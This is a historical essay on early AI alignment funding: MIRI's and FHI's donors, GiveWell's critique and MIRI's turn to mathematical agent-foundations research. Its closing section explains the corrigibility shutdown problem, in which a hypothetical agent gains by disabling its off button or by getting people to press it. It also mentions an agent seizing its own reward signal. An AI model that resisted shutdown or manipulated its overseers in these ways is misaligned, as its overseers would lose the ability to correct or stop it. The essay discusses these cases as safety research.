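# Did early funding tilt AI alignment research toward agent foundations?

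## The question, the institutions and the terms

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than their builders. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford did almost all the work explicitly aimed at the dangers of superintelligent machines. Together they spent less than $2 million that year, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a tally of budgets on the website of AI Impacts, a small research group. FHI worked mainly on strategy. MIRI did most of the technical research, and its agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data and is the method behind today's leading AI systems.

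With hindsight, that looks like an odd use of the money. One possible explanation is that the two institutes' few donors, many of whom knew one another, favoured mathematical theories of ideal agents and neglected research on the learning systems that companies went on to build. This may be right, but it combines four separate claims, about who paid, what the researchers worked on, why they worked on it and whether anything was lost. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next.

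### The institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original mission was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. For several years its staff mostly wrote for the public and helped to run a conference. In 2013 it took the name MIRI and turned to technical research. It has always done this research outside universities.

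The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 and led it until the university closed it in 2024. Its researchers studied several threats to humanity's long-run future, including AI. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced a wide readership to the threat from AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also started in 2014, and volunteers ran it at first. In January 2015 it held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. FLI distributed much of that money through an open competition, which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes as the first set of grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety.

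Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It made AI risk a priority in March 2015, so its money can't explain the state of the field in 2014. After 2016 it became the field's largest philanthropic funder. It matters here mostly for its judgments, because its staff published their reasons for giving or withholding money. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, but documents from the period use the older name.

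### Three kinds of research

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of how an ideal agent embedded in the world should reason, decide and trust its successors. The name comes from MIRI's agenda, which *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out. One of the agenda's problems concerns prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor that receives a stream of bits, treats every computable process as a possible source, gives more weight to simpler processes and forecasts the next bit. This predictor stands outside the world it forecasts. A real machine is part of its world and runs on that world's physics, so it needs to consider only worlds that contain it. The problem of naturalized induction is to specify which worlds those are and what makes one simpler than another. A solution would be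 a formal definition, perhaps with theorems about it, that does not depend on how anyone builds the machine.

MIRI calls the core of this programme highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) describes its aim as an account of reasoning and decision-making that is "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying". Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety at the time. His definition is useful because he was sceptical of HRAD and wrote it after long conversations with its supporters.

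Machine-learning safety research tries to make systems trained from data behave as intended, and tests its methods on such systems. A typical question is what happens when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. For example, engineers might train a classifier on images from one hospital's scanner and then install it in another hospital with a different machine. Researchers want the classifier either to keep performing well or to detect that the images are unfamiliar and refer the case to a person. Open Philanthropy listed this problem, which it called robustness to context changes, among the directions it found promising in 2015, and pointed to a project on detecting anomalies by Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. Progress in this field consists of methods with measured error rates.

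Macrostrategy is FHI's term for research on how present actions affect humanity's long-run future, and it includes AI strategy. A macrostrategist might ask whether people would be safer if superintelligent machines arrived before or after other dangerous technologies, such as cheap tools for engineering pathogens. The answer would be an argument, supported by historical evidence or a simple model where possible.

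These definitions fit research better than they fit organisations and people. MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda in May 2016 and described a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy as support for both agendas (MIRI 2016). Parts of the 2014 agenda also appealed to machine-learning researchers. It included work on agents that tolerate their programmers' errors and on specifying what a system should value, and Dewey reports that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley later published on both. Paul Christiano wrote agent foundations papers early in his career and later became a leading advocate of training systems on human judgements. MIRI's budget is therefore a usable measure of spending on agent foundations for 2014 and a rougher one for later years.

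### Four claims

*Concentration* is the claim that a few donors who knew one another paid for most of the dedicated work. Tax filings, donor lists and gift dates are direct evidence on this claim. The 2014 figures are only partial evidence because they show where the money was spent, not who gave it. Thousands of small gifts could in principle have funded the two institutes. For the years up to 2012, the *Timeline of AI safety* names two key funders: Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

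Whether donors and recipients knew each other is a separate question. When Open Philanthropy added its own money to the FLI competition, it disclosed that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, that his predecessor at MIRI had become a GiveWell analyst, and that a staff member involved in the decision had worked at FHI. This evidence dates from 2015 and concerns a funder that came late to the field. It makes it plausible that earlier giving followed similar personal ties, but doesn't show that it did.

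The claim of concentration also depends on which research is counted. AI Impacts included only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) from machine superintelligence. A computer scientist who spent 2014 proving that aircraft software meets its specification would not appear in the total, although the work might turn out to be relevant. The claim therefore applies only to a small, self-identified field. Nobody has measured the wider body of research in the same way, and the survey's compiler thought doing so would be much harder.

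*Lean* here means that technical work in this field inclined toward mathematics. Papers, job advertisements and researchers' time are better evidence of this than budgets, and the answer depends on whether agent foundations is measured as a share of all dedicated work or only of technical work. FHI and MIRI had roughly equal shares of the 2014 spending, so agent foundations made up at most about half of all dedicated work but nearly all of the technical part. Budgets become even less reliable once companies enter the field. AI Impacts roughly estimated that a safety researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, and warned that someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI might count for about ten times as much spending, regardless of any change in the value of their research. Comparing spending alone will therefore exaggerate the later shift to machine learning.

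*Causation* is the claim that the donor network produced the lean. It could have done so in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence. Donors might have asked for mathematics, in which case letters or grant conditions should mention it. They might have had no preference for mathematics and backed people who were already interested in it, in which case the researchers' interest should predate the money. Or they might have found recipients only through friends, so that a machine-learning researcher with a good idea never learned that there was anyone to ask. This last possibility would leave almost no documents, and the best test of it is which applications arrived once somebody issued an open call.

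Any of these explanations has to compete with the reasons the researchers gave. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they chose problems that were immediately tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to delegate to later AI systems. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial to reliable software, primarily because an active community already worked on it. A group that applied these rules in 2014 could well have chosen a mathematical agenda whoever funded it, since there were no superintelligent systems to experiment on and plenty of people were already improving neural networks. But a published rationale is weak evidence of motive. Researchers may choose principles that fit what they already enjoy, and an institute with this agenda may have existed only because donors found the same principles persuasive.

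*Harm* is the claim that the lean left the world worse off than some achievable alternative would have. Assessing it requires judging what agent foundations produced, what the same money could have bought elsewhere in 2014, and replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would have funded or done the work anyway. Replaceability can strengthen the case for an unpopular option. Dewey doubted that HRAD would help much, but he counted in its favour that other researchers and funders were far more likely to neglect it than other alignment work. If a company was going to pay for research on neural networks in any case, a donor who paid for it first may have changed little.

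Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, instead criticizes the practical side of alignment research. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers who turned to practical work on large models did much to advance AI capabilities, most visibly through the methods that fed into ChatGPT. He is not confident that this acceleration was bad for the world, but he objects that people who had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the reverse. On his account, an earlier move to machine learning might have been no improvement, so a reader who agrees with him would reject the claim of harm while accepting the claims that lead up to it.

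### Tilted compared with what?

From here on, "tilt" means a larger share for one research direction than a stated baseline would give it. Without a baseline, the word only expresses disapproval. Three baselines are useful, but each has a defect.

One baseline for judging tilt is what AI researchers at large would have chosen. Some evidence of their preferences comes from Dewey, who observed that HRAD had won fewer strong advocates among them than he would expect of a very promising programme. He conceded that this was partly because MIRI was distant from academia and wrote in an unfamiliar way. He also believed that MIRI's decision theory was a real advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, so a lack of advocates does not always mean that the work is poor. This baseline is especially hard to apply to 2014. Most AI researchers were not thinking about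 superintelligence then and might have chosen to fund no dedicated work on it, in which case any institute devoted to the subject would count as tilted.

Another baseline is what informed funders later judged best. Open Philanthropy spent months on MIRI's work in 2016 and concluded that agent foundations had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other directions it would consider supporting, though it called this conclusion particularly tentative. These funders had thought hard about the problem, unlike most AI researchers, and had seen two more years of progress in deep learning. They were hardly outsiders, since many of the staff belonged to the effective altruism movement (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good), which they considered MIRI part of. Their judgment also changed. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years,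 up from $500,000 for one year.

Under this baseline, HRAD research could have received too large a share of funding without receiving too much money. Dewey thought in 2017 that MIRI was about the right size for HRAD research, but he wanted much more of other kinds of alignment work. On that view, the 2014 portfolio's main fault would be what it lacked, and cutting MIRI's budget would have corrected the percentages without adding any machine-learning projects.

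The remaining baseline is the set of proposals available at the time. It is the fairest test of a donor's own conduct, because donors can fund only what is proposed. The 2014 set has to be reconstructed, because the first open call came in 2015. FLI's competition that year drew nearly 300 applicants and funded 37 projects. Even there, Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat less prominent among the winners than its importance in current research would suggest. Its staff suspected that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the effort of applying, but they did not get to ask. The 2015 pool probably overstates what was available in 2014, since by then a conference and $10 million had advertised the subject.

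An invented case shows how much the answer depends on the choice of baseline. A donor gives $1 million to technical AI safety in one year, $600,000 of it to mathematical theory and $400,000 to machine-learning safety. AI researchers surveyed say they would have put 10% into theory. Several years later, a panel of experienced grantmakers concludes that theory should have received 30%. The sound proposals the donor received that year requested $2 million in total, including $1.2 million for theory.

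| Baseline | Share for theory | Donor's share | Tilt toward theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at large | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Informed funders, later | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Proposals available | 60% | 60% | none |

Her budget is heavily tilted by the first measure and neutral by the last. Her circle may still have influenced it, though, because the proposals may have reached her through them. If she had advertised, and strangers had sent in another $4 million of sound proposals, all for machine-learning safety, theory would have made up $1.2 million of the $6 million proposed, or 20%. The same grants would then have been tilted toward theory by 40 points.

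## Who paid for MIRI and FHI before 2013

The early finances of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, are fairly easy to reconstruct for such a small charity. It filed yearly tax returns, it publishes a list of its larger contributors, and two outsiders examined it closely in 2011 and 2012. Because FHI was part of a university, it left far fewer public records of its finances.

### From the founders to Peter Thiel

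Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded the institute and provided its first funding. From April 2001, it could accept tax-deductible gifts. Yudkowsky announced this in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. He described the institute as analysing AI designed to understand and improve itself, and as "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI".

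The institute stayed tiny for years. At the end of 2004 it held about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of its filings for 2002 to 2009. The analysis appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky set up in 2009, but its author had no connection with the institute. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research rather than a salary.

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Ten months later Thiel led a campaign that matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he joined the board of advisers in February 2006, days before the campaign closed. The move may have helped attract him. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of the same analysis, one LessWrong user complained that the institute was paying Silicon Valley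 prices for work it could do anywhere, and another replied that it would probably never have won Thiel's support from Atlanta. The reply is a guess, but the dates are consistent with it.

Donations rose from 2006 onward, and most of the money came from a few people. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra Jr $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of the year's donations. The analyst had expected to find many small donors among futurism enthusiasts, and concluded that this expectation had been badly wrong. According to the draft, the institute would have to cut its activities if it lost any major donor.

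### Revenue from 2009 to 2012

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in a database of charity tax filings, lists extracted figures from 2010 onward. The institute's chief operating officer reported gross receipts of $631,794 for 2009.

| Year | Revenue | Gifts | Programme income | Asset sales | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | none | $644,669 |
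| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | none | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 |

Gifts fell from 83% of revenue in 2010 to 62% in 2012, partly because the institute earned more from its events. The 2012 asset sales may include the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, which Singularity University acquired that December.

Thiel was still the largest single source at the start of this period. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed staff of the institute and published his notes. Karnofsky (2011) reports income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would be 36% to 50% of the total. That range is probably too high, because the 2010 filing shows more income than the staff had estimated. Thiel's $250,000 is about a third of the $756,002 of gifts in that filing.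 The notes describe the figures as rough, and the main interviewee ran a visiting programme, not the accounts.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives totals for individual donors, but these cover the institute's whole history, so they are hard to use for the years before 2013. As of April 2026 it lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, $639,196 from Edwin Evans and $146,700 from Cartmell. Thiel seems to have given until 2015, and Tallinn has given within the past five years, so both totals include later gifts. The list also includes only donors who wish to appear on it. Zahra and the Atkinses are missing, so it understates how much the earliest donors mattered. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors in all, but that number is little help in working out where the money came from.

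### How the institute found its donors

The Singularity Summit brought the institute some income, but was more valuable for introducing it to wealthy sympathizers. The institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and held the first one at Stanford that May. Attendance was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. The 2010 Summit made a surplus, though staff described the event to Karnofsky as only slightly revenue-positive. The Summit did not recruit Thiel as a donor, since his matching campaign had ended three months before the first one.

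LessWrong reached a different public through Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and some of its readers came to the Bay Area as visiting fellows. Staff told Karnofsky that the fellows programme had nearly paid for itself in donations. In a comment under *SIAI*, Louie Helm of the institute also asked readers to raise money, offering to coordinate volunteers and urging them to join a Facebook page that had stalled at $9,606.01. *SIAI* itself describes an earlier pledge that was only enough to send one person to a short training camp, and ends with a decision to give more. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first encountered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began to publish in 2010.

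Staff said Tallinn became a donor after he spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and found nobody. Between December 2010 and January 2011, he and Evans, an entrepreneur, matched other people's gifts up to $125,000.

All of this was network-driven funding, in which donors find and judge recipients mainly through personal and community ties. Donors came through a conference, a website or personal contact, and had no open call that would let them compare the institute with other groups. But the network extended beyond friends, as small donors mostly discovered the institute through its writing. Matching campaigns also gave small donors some influence over how much the large donors gave.

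### FHI's different route

FHI's early money came through Oxford. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and to the James Martin 21st Century School, an interdisciplinary research school that the computing author James Martin had paid the university to set up. Martin did not come from the LessWrong or Summit communities, and his gift reached the researchers through the university. FHI was not a separate charity and filed no tax return, so there is no public yearly record of its donors and income to compare with the table above. The claim that a single circle of donors paid for both institutes is therefore much weaker for FHI in these years than for the Singularity Institute.

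MIRI and FHI shared ideas. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), for which Yudkowsky wrote chapters. In 2012 Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published a paper on "oracle AI", a powerful system that its owners confine to answering questions. The Singularity Institute cited that paper in its own introductory paper. These links between researchers are not evidence of who paid them, but they do show the kind of work FHI produced, which was philosophy and strategy and included no experiments on learning systems.

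### What the money bought

Karnofsky's 2011 notes list what the Singularity Institute's staff were doing. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books about rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to place the institute's ideas in academic publications. The visiting fellows were working on models of friendliness (having goals compatible with what humans want) and on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. The institute cost about $500,000 a year to run. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month.

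The institute had made some attempts at software. In 2001 it started to develop Flare, a programming language intended for building AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003. In 2008 it supported OpenCog, its research director Ben Goertzel's effort to build a general AI system. Neither project was safety research in the later sense.

A small part of the output was mathematical. *SIAI* reproduces a list of ten papers and talks by staff and fellows in 2009, most of which deal with forecasting, arms control or machine ethics. The clearest exception is a paper by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, on an idealised agent built on the same principle as Solomonoff's predictor. De Blanc asked whether such an agent can compare its options by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. He proved, under certain assumptions, that if there is no upper limit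 to how much the agent can value an outcome, the expected utility of every option is undefined.

There are other early signs of the later programme. In April 2011 the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) opened with a "Mathematical Theory of General Intelligence", which would define intelligence formally using probability theory and algorithmic information theory. Staff told Karnofsky that they were laying theoretical groundwork in decision theory. One of their main questions was how a machine could keep the same overall goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. This question returned in the 2014 agenda as Vingean reflection.

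Early donors could therefore have known that the institute was interested in mathematics. But they could not have been choosing the 2014 agenda, which nobody had written yet. Mathematics was also a small part of the work they funded, so a donor who wanted theorems in 2009 would have had little reason to be satisfied.

The largest donor, Thiel, may also not have cared about the theory at all. In 2012 Karnofsky noted that he had found no public statement by Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views. After watching Thiel speak, Karnofsky thought that he favoured faster innovation in general and might support the institute for the sake of the Summit. Vassar left the institute in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a personalised medical research company, with Tallinn as a partner and $500,000 from Thiel. Their support for Vassar in an unrelated business suggests that these donors were backing people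 as much as a line of research.

This does not rule out donor influence. Yudkowsky published a long technical account of how to design a Friendly AI in 2001, so his interest in formal goals for self-modifying machines came before any money from Thiel or Tallinn. Their money kept him and his colleagues employed until the institute turned to mathematical research in 2013. If the donors tilted the field toward agent foundations in these years, they most plausibly did so by keeping the institute going when its founder already thought in those terms.

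### GiveWell's assessment

The institute's supporters had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and his plan to attend that year's Summit to learn more. In the February 2011 interview, he agreed that an AI with hostile goals threatened humanity's existence, but doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. Its staff told him that they had no immediate plans for more funding and pointed him to Tallinn. Karnofsky and Tallinn corresponded from May to June that year.

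Karnofsky (2012) posted the full assessment on LessWrong in May 2012 and made three objections to the institute's theory. He asked readers to imagine that it had built a vastly superhuman AI with a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, about cryptography, where researchers have often proved a scheme secure and later found that the proof was wrong or relied on a poor definition of security. A theory of friendliness could fail in the same ways, and nobody would be able to test it on a smaller scale first.

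Another objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He said that both kinds of program start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can leave out the execution as long as they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software worked this way, and that a general AI probably could too. Such a system might help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make earlier theories of friendliness unnecessary.

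The institute's defenders raised several objections to this argument. Some told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would almost certainly arise by rewriting its own code, and that this process would produce an agent. He replied that programmers could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving them with a better tool. Others argued that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. Some said that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people.

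His remaining objection was that the institute's picture of the future relied on a sudden jump from specialised programs to an all-powerful general one. If specialised tools improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written in advance would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or unimportant.

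Karnofsky was also critical of the organisation. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, little effort to test itself against outside standards, and unsupported confidence in its own rationality. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, pointed to poor controls. He did not recommend the institute, and thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving. He still considered reducing risks to human survival a promising cause, and advised donors who shared this view to put their money in a dedicated fund until a better option appeared.

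Karnofsky's advice helps show what other proposals were available to donors in 2012. He wanted researchers to learn from experiments before they trusted a theory, which is closer in spirit to machine-learning safety than to agent foundations. But even he, the institute's most thorough critic, named no other group for donors to support and did not tell them to move their money to researchers working on learning systems.

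Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft and wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the tool argument in the latter group. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not answer the example of ordinary software. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both posted longer replies by September. In the discussion under the assessment, Muehlhauser said that the institute had for years neglected basics such as a donor database and proper accounting, and that "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things".

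Gifts rose by about half between 2011 and 2012, so the review did not visibly deter donors, although gifts might have risen further without it. The review affected funding later, through the people involved in it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had joined the first call with Tallinn and commented on a draft of the review. Nick Beckstead, who went on to work at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy, also commented on the draft, as did Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures became Open Philanthropy's main funder. Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk and led Open Philanthropy's giving in the field.

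## MIRI's turn to mathematical research, 2013–2014

Seven months after Karnofsky's assessment, the Singularity Institute sold the conference through which it had met many of its supporters. The buyer was Singularity University, which taught courses on new technologies in Silicon Valley. The two names were easy to confuse, so the institute agreed to change its own. It had also moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, so research was now the only activity it still ran itself.

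In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building had produced a community large enough to recruit researchers from. He said that most of the money from the sale of the Summit conference would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". If the institute kept to that plan, the first reserve for its new programme came from that sale, not from a donor who could set terms. Several major donors did offer that winter to match gifts up to $115,000, and the institute said in its appeal that the money would help pay for a move into research. Those donors knew about the planned move, but nothing in the appeal indicates that they had asked for it.

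The new name followed on 30 January 2013. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan name, and warned that an organisation's work can change, so it chose a name that revealed little about its work (MIRI, 2013). Its plans were much more specific. *MIRI's April newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2013) reported that the institute held a party in San Francisco on 11 April to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute.

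### Why mathematics

MIRI published its reasons two days later, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI (2013) divided its past research into exposition, strategy and work on Friendly AI, and divided the last into philosophy and mathematics. Philosophy covered problems that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, while mathematics covered problems that had a precise statement, even if nobody could solve them. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would gradually become mathematics problems, as the vague notion of information had when Claude Shannon defined it mathematically.

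MIRI turned to mathematical research partly because FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to publicise the dangers of AI with the prestige of their universities behind them, and Bostrom's forthcoming book would cover much of the exposition. MIRI still valued strategic research but thought that very few people could do it well, so more funding would not easily produce more of it. It believed that it had an advantage in Friendly AI theory because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side.

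The last reason was to attract academics' attention. A mathematician can quickly understand a precise problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries about the future, whereas strategy papers depend on several assumptions that many academics reject. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians read and commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of MIRI posting it.

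MIRI compared mathematics with outreach, exposition, strategy and philosophy, but did not mention experiments on learning systems. This suggests that MIRI never weighed theory against machine-learning safety before choosing theory, which is some evidence of how the tilt toward agent foundations arose. MIRI also didn't list donors' preferences among its reasons, though it would be unlikely to do so in a public post that ends by asking for money.

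MIRI's leaders gave a fuller account in private on 27 October 2013, when Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three critics, Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom MIRI (2014) introduced as "three additional members of the effective altruism community". According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky thought that civilisation would not solve the problem of friendliness by itself, so MIRI should gather the people who could solve it and find the money to pay them. He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to an AI project unconcerned with safety decades later. He thought the project that used them would have to care about safety from the start.

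Muehlhauser's motives were more mixed. He thought that technical problems attracted more capable people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too, so he was inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. He also expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to design a safe system. He said the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought machine learning might well succeed first, and this worried him, so MIRI's turn to mathematics didn't depend on a forecast that machine learning would fail.

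### Workshops and the first hires

MIRI had tried the new approach before announcing it. From 11 to 18 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Christiano (University of California, Berkeley), Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (both of Google) met to work on a single problem (MIRI 2013). The institute mainly wanted to find out how large a team should be and whether any progress on the problem was possible.

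The problem concerned a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which shows that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. This matters for a machine that has to reason about its own beliefs. The four participants found a way round the theorem for a system that assigns probabilities to sentences. Such a system can represent its own probabilities to any desired accuracy but never exactly, and this inexactness prevents the contradiction. The participants estimated that a week's work had yielded the equivalent of one to three papers.

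Encouraged, MIRI held five workshops in 2013, which MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes.

| Month | Participants | Length | Subject and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | 3 weeks | Many open problems; progress on probabilistic logic, cooperation between programs and trust in successors |
| July | 8 | 1 week | Reasoners with limited powers of deduction, and agents that reason about themselves; slower progress |
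| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory; new test problems |
| November | 11 | 1 week | July's subjects again, at FHI in Oxford |
| December | 13 | 1 week | The same subjects; seven technical reports |

Thirty-five researchers attended at least one workshop. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and three held faculty posts. Most of the rest were graduate students or independent researchers.

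MIRI searched for researchers more openly than it had searched for donors, which bears on the claim that a closed network shaped the research. It opened an application page in June and received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23. But it was looking for mathematicians and directed newcomers to a list of recommended mathematics courses, so the application process could not reveal what a specialist in neural networks would have proposed.

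At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Two workshop participants, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, joined him in the first half of 2014. Soares had used the course list to teach himself enough mathematics to attend a workshop the year before. Fallenstein had been a mathematics student in Vienna and one of the institute's unpaid collaborators. Four more researchers followed in 2015. With so few researchers, one or two hires with a different background would have changed the balance of technical work in the whole field.

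Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. But the workshops had led to less independent work by outsiders than he had hoped, and the strongest researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's papers were not formal or clear enough. He had also noticed that people did more useful work when they thought of their subject as Friendly AI, while those who treated it as ordinary mathematics could spend all day on neighbouring questions that were no use to MIRI. This weakened one of the arguments from April, that a mathematician need not care about AI to contribute.

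### The problems in the 2014 agenda

The agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 has six topics. Four of them, together called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), concern an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has. Of the other two, one concerns an agent that lets people correct its mistakes, and the other concerns an agent that learns what people value.

Besides naturalized induction, MIRI's researchers wanted a way to measure how well an agent does in the real world. The best existing measure, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by the reward it observes in every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones. An agent could score highly by seizing control of its own reward signal, so the score should depend on the state of the world instead. That raises another problem, which they called ontology identification. Suppose an agent's goal is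 to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the agent comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, something has to determine which parts of that model count as carbon atoms.

*Decision theory.* Choosing the best action means comparing what would happen under each one. But a deterministic program will take only one action, and it's unclear what "would happen" means for the others. The authors' example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copy will always make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual betrayal and mutual cooperation,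 and the program should prefer cooperation. A satisfactory theory would have to account for such logical links, including links to programs that are written in a different language or match only 98% of the time. Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory was one promising start.

*Logical uncertainty.* When a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes, ordinary probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is inside. It cannot represent the doubt of someone who knows exactly how the machine works but cannot work out where the ball will land, because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of what they believe. One approach is to spread probability over all complete and consistent sets of answers to mathematical questions, but it is hard to choose the initial distribution. Hutter and colleagues had defined one with attractive properties,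 and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computer can approximate it. MIRI's 2016 logical induction paper made substantial progress on this topic.

*Vingean reflection* is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart. The designer therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor.

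A corrigible agent cooperates when its makers try to change it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, treats the simplest test case, the shutdown problem, at length. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of whatever it values if it keeps working. Its designers add a button, and once someone presses it, the agent gets value only from shutting down, which is worth 10 units. The agent now gains by disabling the button. If the designers make shutdown worth 200 units, it gains by getting somebody to press the button.

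Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction that always raises the value of shutdown to what the agent would have expected without it, which in this example means adding 90 to the original 10. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent the button press. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will leave the button out of a successor if that saves a little effort. The researchers wanted an agent that would repair a broken button and pass the safeguard on to its successors, and nobody knew how to specify one.

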